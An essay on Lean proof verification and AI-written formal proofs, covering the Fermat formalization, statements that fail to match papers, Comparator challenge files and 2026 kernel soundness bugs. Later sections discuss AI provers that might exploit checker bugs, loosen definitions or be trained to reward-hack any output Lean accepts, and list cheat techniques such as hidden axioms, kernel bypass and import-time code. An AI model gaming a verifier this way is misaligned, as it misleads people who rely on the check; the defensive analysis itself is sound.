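The Liquid Tensor Experiment took volunteers roughly eighteen months, according to *Prove2Me* (2026). Within about six months, they had formalized the part that worried Scholze. He also came to understand better why the proof works, because the volunteers kept asking him questions and looking for simpler routes.

Scholze understood the theorem better than almost anyone, but reading the proof had not been enough to reassure him. A check that he could not have done by eye did reassure him. He could judge the statement being checked for himself, so his trust was not blind. People also accept text they have not read when they have good reason to trust the program that handles it. In 1979 the computer scientist W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces.

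De Millo and colleagues were right that a long verification is a poor way to communicate. Asperti and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that proofs have always served both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A proof assistant can do the certifying, which the reviewers of Hales's proof had struggled to do, and leave people to look for the explanation.

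Mathlib contradicts the prediction that no community could form. De Millo and colleagues thought a verifier would read someone else's work only to "swipe something" from it, but a shared library exists largely for that kind of reuse. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The project's organizers published a map of all the statements they needed, and volunteers took on one statement at a time. Lean checked each contribution, so the organizers could accept proofs from people they had never met. Even Lipton's blog published a post, *The Future of Mathematics?* (2020), discussing how Lean might change mathematics.

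The warning about small changes has held up better. For years, theorems formalized in one version of Lean could break in the next, and volunteers had to keep repairing the library. People also remain responsible for translating informal language into formal language, as Maurer conceded at the time.

### When AI does the formalizing

For decades, the labor required to formalize proofs was a serious obstacle. Few results justify 20 work-years of checking, and the people doing it had to know both the mathematics and the proof assistant well. In autoformalization, an AI system reads an ordinary paper or textbook and writes the formal version.

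Hales dates the arrival of automatic formalization as a practical method to 2026. In September 2025, a system from the company Math Inc. had formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology produced in two weeks. In May, researchers at Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

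A dispute early in 2026 revived some of the concerns of 1979. Sidharth Hariharan, a doctoral student, and his colleagues had spent almost two years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Math Inc. had been contributing to the project, but then stopped communicating and completed the proof with its own AI. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. Hariharan's team had wanted to understand the argument better and produce reusable pieces for a library, but AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded and hard to reuse.

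The volunteers who formalized Scholze's theorem had to think about the argument, so formalizing it was itself a social process. But an AI system can produce a formal proof that no person has worked through.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is the largest example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year and the help of Richard Taylor to close. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has five years of funding to formalize a modern version, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by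 the 1980s in that time.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's first attempts failed because its AI agents lost track of the project. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that breaks a large proof into "cards". Each card contains one statement, and a graph shows which other cards its proof depends on. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal.

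Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had already approved. The second agent rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled a multiplication that can't be cancelled. Similarly, doubling 3 and doubling 9 on a clock face both give 6, so you can't cancel the doubling and conclude that 3 equals 9. If the kernel works correctly, it can't accept a proof of a false lemma, so this sort of review mainly saves agents from spending hours trying to prove one.

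After eleven days, the platform marked the theorem as proved. The final version uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

The platform's mark didn't yet establish that a result was proved, because Prove2Me had compiled each card separately, assuming the statements of the cards it depended on were true. If card A relied on card B and card B relied on card A, both could pass without either being proved. One agent told the team that the honest description for the moment was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

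The team recompiled every card the next morning and built the whole proof as one Lean project the day after. That build fails if any step still contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the theorem matched the one in a short reference file and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. The independent checker nanoda, slightly modified to run faster, also accepted the entire proof.

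Buzzard had been 99.9% sure that Wiles's theorem was right. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the formal proof. Referees had already checked Wiles's proof. He was excited because the same method could be used on papers that nobody has checked so carefully.

Results from that autumn support him. By November, Anthropic's researchers could repeat the Fermat formalization in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof no single person has followed. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable. So the social process of checking proofs had missed dozens of mistakes, but on this evidence mathematicians were right to accept the theorem.

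### Who can check 13 million lines

The Fermat files are public, so in principle anyone can check them. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes trying. He put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory do anything, including delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and it also passed comparator.

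The main obstacle to checking the proof is memory rather than computing time. A full build needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so checking it requires borrowing or renting a large server and knowing how to use it. Anthropic reports that the build takes just under six hours on 96 cores, or about 560 processor hours. Regenerating and checking the log for the Pythagorean triples problem takes about 29,000 processor hours.

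Buzzard tested Anthropic's claim on a machine that Anthropic provided, so somebody determined to deceive him could have tampered with it. This isn't a strong reason for doubt, because anyone suspicious can rent a server elsewhere and repeat the build without asking Anthropic.

Because each card compiles separately, a few thousand volunteers with laptops might also share the work, each rechecking some of the cards. But every volunteer would have to trust the others' reports, and a single bad card could leave the theorem unproved.

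The check may also get harder to repeat as software changes. When Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33, about a fifth of the proof files needed individual repairs. Someone who wants to repeat the check in ten years will probably have to make similar repairs or find a copy of the 2026 software.

It is unlikely that anyone will read the whole proof. Anthropic published the files without comments, and by Claude's count about two in five of the theorem statements repeat a statement in another file word for word. Many of the famous results used along the way appear only in restricted versions. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts with the original papers and found many differences in scope and wording, though none that established a mathematical error. These differences don't weaken the final theorem,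 because the kernel has checked that what was proved is enough to imply it. But they matter to anyone who wants to cite an intermediate result, and Anthropic's documentation warns against citing these results as the general theorems.

Most people who believe the formal proof is correct will therefore be relying on Buzzard or somebody like him. This is still Hardwig's chain of trust, but the person at the end of it has run a check and doesn't need to have followed every step. That helps unknown authors. The Simons Foundation notes that mathematicians, who can't verify everything they use, tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. When Anthropic's email arrived, Buzzard didn't recognize the sender's name and assumed it came from a crank. Once he had the files and a big enough machine, he could check the proof without relying on the sender's reputation.

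He also had an unusually easy statement to check. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in four lines of Lean using only whole numbers, addition and powers, while the definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups take thousands of lines.

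## Whether the formal statement matches the claim

Most formal statements are harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual argument from a Lean check to the truth of a paper goes like this:

1. The kernel accepts the proof.
2. So the formal statement is a theorem.
3. The formal statement says what the paper says.
4. So the paper's claim is true.

The kernel doesn't check anything in line 3, because the paper is not part of its input. It would give the same result if somebody attached the wrong PDF to the code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, also treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions.

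### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In his Xena post on Lean checks, Buzzard gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ does not equal $c^n$. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Adding the conditions $a > 0$ and $b > 0$ makes it true. Lean compiles the false version without an error, because one can write a statement in a file without asserting that it is true.

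This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel works. It would matter more in a contest that also rewards disproofs. *FrontierMath Erdos* (2026), a set of open problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives credit for a Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation. If Buzzard's line were on such a list, an AI system could get credit for disproving it with three zeros, even though this would not refute Fermat's Last Theorem.

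### Statements that are too easy to prove

A mistake that makes a statement weaker is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a proof, and Lean will accept it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number $n$ from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis's version says that for each such $n$ there are odd primes $p$ and $q$ with

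$$(p + q) - n = 0.$$

With ordinary subtraction, $p + q - n = 0$ means that $p + q = n$. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the equation holds whenever $p + q$ is at most $n$. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every $n$ from 6 up, and the proof is very short.

Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, a proof-checking tool from the Lean project, and all six of its kernel checks accepted it. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right total only for 6. The kernels were correct to accept the proof, because the statement is true under Lean's rule for subtraction, and a seventh kernel would have accepted it for the same reason.

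A formal statement can look like the claim but mean something else because of how its terms are defined. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents three such proofs. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, another proves the same equation by redefining the plus sign, and the third proves that 1 is prime under a definition that fails to exclude 1. All three passed every automated check, including the separate checker nanoda.

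People also make such mistakes by accident. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem was about a series of random steps, each of which averages zero given everything that happened before it. An indexing error made the Lean version also require each step to be known in advance. A step that is already known equals its average, which here is zero, so the theorem covered only a process that never moves. The project later corrected the definition.

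Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for faults in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problem statements and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the 13 collections they checked include several versions of the same problems. The checks also can't detect when a statement leaves out part of the question. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version omitted the second part.

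### How much there is to read

A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the zeros in Buzzard's line, but other statements need far more reading. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Mathlib does not yet define some of the objects that the conjecture mentions, so the proposal has to define them.

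Axiom proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The file containing that statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that the part with the relevant definitions is about 5,600 lines long. The definitions include all the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. Most of these are not yet in Mathlib. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

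A reader checking what a formal statement means needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use in turn. The rest of the code doesn't affect what the statement means. Qiu and colleagues give an example from a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle. The main theorem depends on 227 pieces of code, and a tool called Lean Compass picks out 14 for a person to read.

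The classification also has no single text to compare the code with. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes work towards formalizing the theorem, points out that independently written books and papers may use the same name for different objects. Two formalizations can each be faithful to their own source and still be incompatible.

Buzzard says that "by far the strongest evidence" that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its code proves it. This argument has some merit, even though it sounds circular. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. Suppose a typing error in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made it describe some other group. The list would then omit the Monster, which is a finite simple group, so the statement would be false and would have no proof. An accepted proof rules out this error and many others like it,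 including ones that a tired reader would miss.

A formal proof doesn't rule out errors in the statement that make the theorem easier to prove. In the classification of finite simple groups, for example, if one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite group, the statement would be trivially true. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would leave out some of the groups it should cover. Somebody could catch a list that is too long by separately proving that every group on it is finite and simple.

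It also matters when the definitions were written. If they were fixed before anyone looked for a proof, finding one is decent evidence that they are right. An AI system that can edit the definitions while it searches might get past a difficulty by loosening one of them, and then a proof is much weaker evidence that the statement is right.

### Lean code that proves something else

Sometimes a reader can find the mismatch without reading the definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of these results, about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

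One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but anyone who wants to rely on the proof of Lech's conjecture still has to check the rest of the argument in the ordinary way.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. That seems fair to OpenAI, but "comes with Lean code" is easy to misread as "verified in Lean", and readers have to open the files to see the difference. Another paper in the collection is about a two-dimensional object, but Qiu and colleagues found that its Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the code.

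For Erdős problem 124, the error came earlier, in the wording of the problem itself. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for the problem without help. When somebody asked in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) whether this was a big deal, Buzzard answered that an expert should first confirm that the statement was correct, "before everyone goes crazy".

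Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem and believed that the Lean version matched the conjecture on the Erdős problems website or was stronger. But the conjecture on the website was easier than it should have been. Terence Tao explained that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key assumption in two of them. Without that assumption, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

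So the formal statement can match the written one and still not be the problem people wanted solved. Aristotle had proved a theorem and usefully exposed a flaw in the website's wording, but it had not solved the harder problem.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem and its written proof

A paper's proof might be wrong even if the formal statement is right. The best-known example of this gap is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that a solution to the equations can break down.

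According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, describes two theorems. The first is that in unbounded space, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar theorem for a fluid whose motion repeats in space. They correspond to alternatives C and D in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem.

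The official description is a good standard for checking the code because it was published long before the proof. The outside force is an essential part of that description. These two theorems do not cover a fluid without an outside force, though someone who hears only that "fluids can blow up" may imagine one. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

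In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that Lean shows the theorem to be true, but they object to treating the Lean check as a check of OpenAI's paper. That paper is more than 120 pages long, and the Lean proof does not follow it everywhere.

They explain the problem with a small example. Let $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is at least 0 for every $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factors $p(x)$ as $(x - 1)(x + 1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, but $p(0)$ is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it replaced the bad factorization with the correct one, $(x - 1)^2(x + 1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the original proof is still wrong.

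Lean code can depart from the written argument whenever an AI system keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. The system succeeds if the code proves the theorem, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument has an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues examine two mismatches between OpenAI's paper and the Lean formalization. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, along with its derivatives up to order $m$. The paper's bound uses derivatives of the input up to order $m + 4$. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order $m + 5$.

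The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers, which act as frequencies. In the paper, the term for a pair at distance $r$ from the origin shrinks like $1/r^3$. The number of pairs at about that distance grows in proportion to $r$, so those pairs together contribute about $r \times 1/r^3 = 1/r^2$. Adding this up over all distances gives a finite total. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like $1/r^4$, which requires an extra derivative.

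The paper's bound therefore looks right too, but it has been checked only by hand, not in Lean. The weaker bound is enough for the final theorem because the inputs have derivatives of every order.

The second, larger mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the difference between the solutions varies in space. It also comes from a substantially different argument, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it. ChatGPT pointed out each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues say checking such mismatches properly takes a lot of careful work.

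They say they are not claiming that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they want it to go through the same peer review as any other proof. This is reasonable, but their abstract slightly overstates the problem when it says that a translation into Lean may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. A successful Lean proof that follows the same plan and most of the same steps is some evidence that the plan works, but weak evidence about any lemma that the Lean code changes or skips.

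A reader could easily take Lemma 8.6 to be one of the "results" that OpenAI's repository promises to formalize, though OpenAI could also reply that this promise doesn't cover every argument in the paper. Such differences are common. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 of them, each linking a line of Lean to a sentence in the written source. A difference is not necessarily an error, because many versions of a proof can be correct.

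A reader who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. But citing Lemma 8.6, or using the paper's method on another equation, requires the written argument to be right at that point.

### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also argue, more generally, that no AI system could translate all of mathematics into Lean faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives an equation involving a number $n$ and defines $N$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r = 1/(N + 1)$ and remarks that $(r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

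If the equation is $x + y = n$, then $x = n$ and $y = 0$ is always a solution, so $N$ doesn't exist and $r$ is meaningless. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation makes $r$ equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark about it. For complicated equations, deciding whether $N$ exists is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so no AI system can always tell whether such a passage makes sense.

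This is true, but it seems to matter little for ordinary papers. An author who defines $N$ is supposed to prove that it exists. A translator can require a Lean proof of existence and refuse to translate the passage if it can't find one. It would sometimes reject a legitimate definition, but it would never have to invent a value. Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that a faithful translator must sometimes refuse. In practice, though, current systems often get credit for any code that compiles, so they have little incentive to refuse.

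### Writing the statement before the proof

One remedy is for a person to write the formal statement, preferably before the AI system starts looking for a proof. According to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev used Aristotle for the Lean proof of Erdős problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

Comparator, the tool that Anthropic's team and Buzzard ran on the Fermat proof, turns this into a procedure. A person whom the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. The user supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox and confirms three things:

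- The two theorems are the same, including every definition that the statement uses.
- The proof relies only on axioms from an approved list.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

A solution that changes the meaning of the plus sign will fail, because the challenge file uses its ordinary meaning. An outsider has to read only the challenge file and any definitions it imports, however long the solution is. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for proofs that might be written to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

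Comparator can't detect an error in the challenge itself. Karazoupis's Goldbach proof passed because Comparator checked it against the weakened statement. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the challenge file and misleading presentation of that file among the remaining risks.

A challenge that leaves a blank for the solver to fill in has another loophole. Comparator's documentation gives the example "the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to ___", where the intended answers are "true" and "false". A solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the equivalence in one step. According to the documentation, solutions to such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

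Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed writing challenge files for many open problems to give everyone an agreed target. A challenge file for Lech's conjecture would have made the mismatch obvious, since Comparator would not have accepted Corollary 5.4 in place of the conjecture. Timothy Chow replied in the same discussion that this works best for well-known conjectures. If the theorem is a new lemma in a preprint, nobody could have stated it in advance, and an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version matches it.

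### Definitions that other people have tested

A challenge file is short only if somebody has already defined the objects it mentions. Experts review the definitions in Mathlib, and later theorems depend on them, so somebody is likely to notice a wrong one. In Rute's discussion, Joseph Myers argued that more of the definitions needed for open problems should go into Mathlib. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures then had more than 4,000 lines of supporting code of its own. Myers added that some definitions would first need more basic theorems about them, to show that they mean what they should.

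Such theorems can be very simple. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime would immediately expose Sonny's faulty definition of a prime, and evaluating Karazoupis's pair of primes at 20 exposes the Goldbach trick just as quickly.

Lean Eval, a public contest for AI provers, combines the two remedies. People write the problem statements once, and a solution counts only if Comparator accepts it. According to Lean's page for the contest, new problems are carefully reviewed and should need mostly existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additions. This limits how much reviewers have to read, but it would exclude the Hodge conjecture for now.

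Human review is slow, so some projects use AI instead. Lean Pool, a collection of nearly 15 million lines of Lean, relies on automatic checks and the judgment of language models. This lets it grow faster than Mathlib, but language models have a mixed record at judging meaning. Meta used mainly other AI systems to check that its formalization of 26 textbooks was faithful, and the formalization was still full of errors. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

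Newer models do better. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 examples from real Lean projects and asked whether the code matched the written mathematics. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time, while answering "no match" to every question would have scored 56%. The 83% partly measures agreement between models, because GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers and a person reviewed only its uncertain answers. A model with this error rate can help experts find suspicious definitions, but somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

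## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Even if someone reads those 5,600 lines and finds every definition correct, anyone who accepts the classification still relies on Lean to have checked the proof properly, and Lean is a program with bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted a worthless proof about a famous open problem.

### What has to work

The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must work correctly for "the checker accepted it" to mean "it is true". The proof script is outside the trusted base, and so is any AI system that wrote it, because the kernel checks what they produce. Lean's trusted base consists of:

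- the logic and its axioms, which must not lead to a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply the rules of that logic correctly
- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, and the runtime, which handles memory and arithmetic with large numbers while the program runs
- the operating system and the hardware

A logic can allow contradictions, as early set theory did when it permitted "the set of all sets that are not members of themselves", which is a member of itself exactly if it isn't. Hales explains that type theory, which Lean uses, avoids this paradox by making such a definition a syntax error. Most Lean proofs also use some or all of three standard axioms. One makes statements equal if they imply each other, one lets a proof pick a member of any type that has members, and one lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal.

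Mathematicians understand this part of the trusted base well. Standard set theory can be extended with an axiom about infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly if this extended set theory is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens that result by showing that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic for a theorem about, say, prime numbers.

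*Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug in Lean's runtime that was still there in April 2026. A 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size for its contents can make a Lean program set aside 23 bytes of memory and then read far more data into that space. The faulty code is in a C layer beneath the program, which a Lean proof about the program would not normally cover.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate search

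A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement. For a long time, such bugs hardly mattered in practice. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, in its entire release history.

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent might find and exploit one instead of writing the difficult proof it had been asked for.

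Honest mistakes seldom trigger a soundness bug, because a wrong proof nearly always contains an ordinary error that the checker catches. Suppose that one wrong proof in ten million gets past the kernel. Mathematicians who write a thousand wrong proofs a year would produce one about every 10,000 years. An AI system that makes ten million attempts to prove a false statement, and keeps whatever Lean accepts, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Outsiders would then see only the accepted proof, not the rejected attempts.

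These made-up numbers overstate the checker's reliability because they are based on random attempts. Training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output will reinforce any trick that gets past the checker. Someone who has studied the kernel's source code may need only one attempt.

Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody explicitly asked it to, and he calls the worry theoretical. That is mildly reassuring, but he could only have seen attempts that someone noticed.

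### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The file contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the file.

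*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that on July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. This was much worse than a bad proof about Collatz, because Lean can turn a proof of `False` into a proof of any statement. The Lean team had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms. A tool called leanchecker also accepted the proof. It replays finished proofs through the same kernel, so it had the same bug.

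The missing check concerned inductive types, whose definitions list the ways to build their members. For example, a tree could be a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. To handle the nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type used only for lists of trees.

Some types also have a phantom parameter, which doesn't affect what their members contain. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped this parameter without checking it. A parameter that broke the typing rules could therefore go undetected, and Kumar's file used one to derive a contradiction.

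Nanoda did check the tag, but the older version had an unrelated bug. Some Lean expressions extract a component of an object, such as the first half of a pair, and include the name of the object's type. The older version didn't check that this name was correct. Kumar's file put an expression with the wrong type name in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file.

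Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A commenter who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* said that Kumar used the kernel bug knowingly, to publicize the launch of a company whose own checker comes with a proof of correctness. So the AI does not seem to have deceived its user, but the file still shows that a fake proof can pass both checkers.

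Kumar's file triggered the bug by using metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean builds a project, to pass the bad definition straight to the kernel. If the definition had been written as ordinary Lean code, the part of Lean that translates code for the kernel would have rejected it. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself. This argument seems right for any checker that has to withstand deliberate attack.

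### More bugs

Less than a week before the Collatz fix, the Lean team repaired a different soundness bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes.

Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five bugs could also let a false proof pass comparator, the tool that compares a proof with a trusted statement, unless the person checking also ran a separate kernel such as nanoda. The Lean team published a second postmortem on August 24, about the wider search for kernel bugs. Version 4.34.0, released in September,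 fixed three soundness issues that Lean's notes attribute to adversarial testing with AI.

People found all of these bugs by looking for them, not because a theorem that people relied on turned out to be false. But a proof that passed only an old kernel needs another check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem started out on Lean 4.30, which has the Collatz bug, and later moved to 4.33, which doesn't.

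### Cheating without a kernel bug

There are easier ways to produce a Lean file that looks fine. Lean will build both of these "theorems":

```lean
theorem first_cheat : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem second_cheat : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

Lean prints a warning about the `sorry`, which is easy to miss among thousands of lines of output, but it prints no warning about the added axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem's proof uses, directly or through earlier results, and counts `sorry` as an axiom. A reader can reject any theorem whose list includes anything beyond the three standard axioms.

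Another trick is to bypass the kernel. Lean has debugging options that record a theorem as proved without checking it. One of Sonny's test files skips the kernel and still builds cleanly, and only replaying the proof reveals that the kernel never checked it.

Code that alters Lean itself is harder to deal with. Thomas, a Lean programmer who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, points out that a file can redefine what the word `theorem` does, so the code below it no longer means what it appears to mean. Just importing a file can run code that writes to the disk and might replace parts of Lean. After that, a reader can't rely on anything Lean prints on that machine, including the list of axioms.

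The remedy is to build the project in a sandbox and export the finished statements and proofs to a plain data file. The file contains nothing that can run, so a fresh copy of the checker can read it safely. Comparator works this way. As recently as September 2025, Rute wrote in *Checking large AI generated projects* that the common answer was to check that the project compiles, uses only the standard axioms, and passes the replay tool. Rute warned that many exploits would get past that tool.

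A theorem's list of axioms can also change for harmless reasons. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, shows a one-line theorem that uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0. Nobody had edited the theorem, but the newer version of Lean found a different proof of a small fact it needed. All three axioms are standard, so the change matters only to someone who promised to avoid the third.

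### Fermat's Last Theorem on one screen

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot, with Lean's blue ticks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) makes clear that this was not another kernel failure, though it looked like one.

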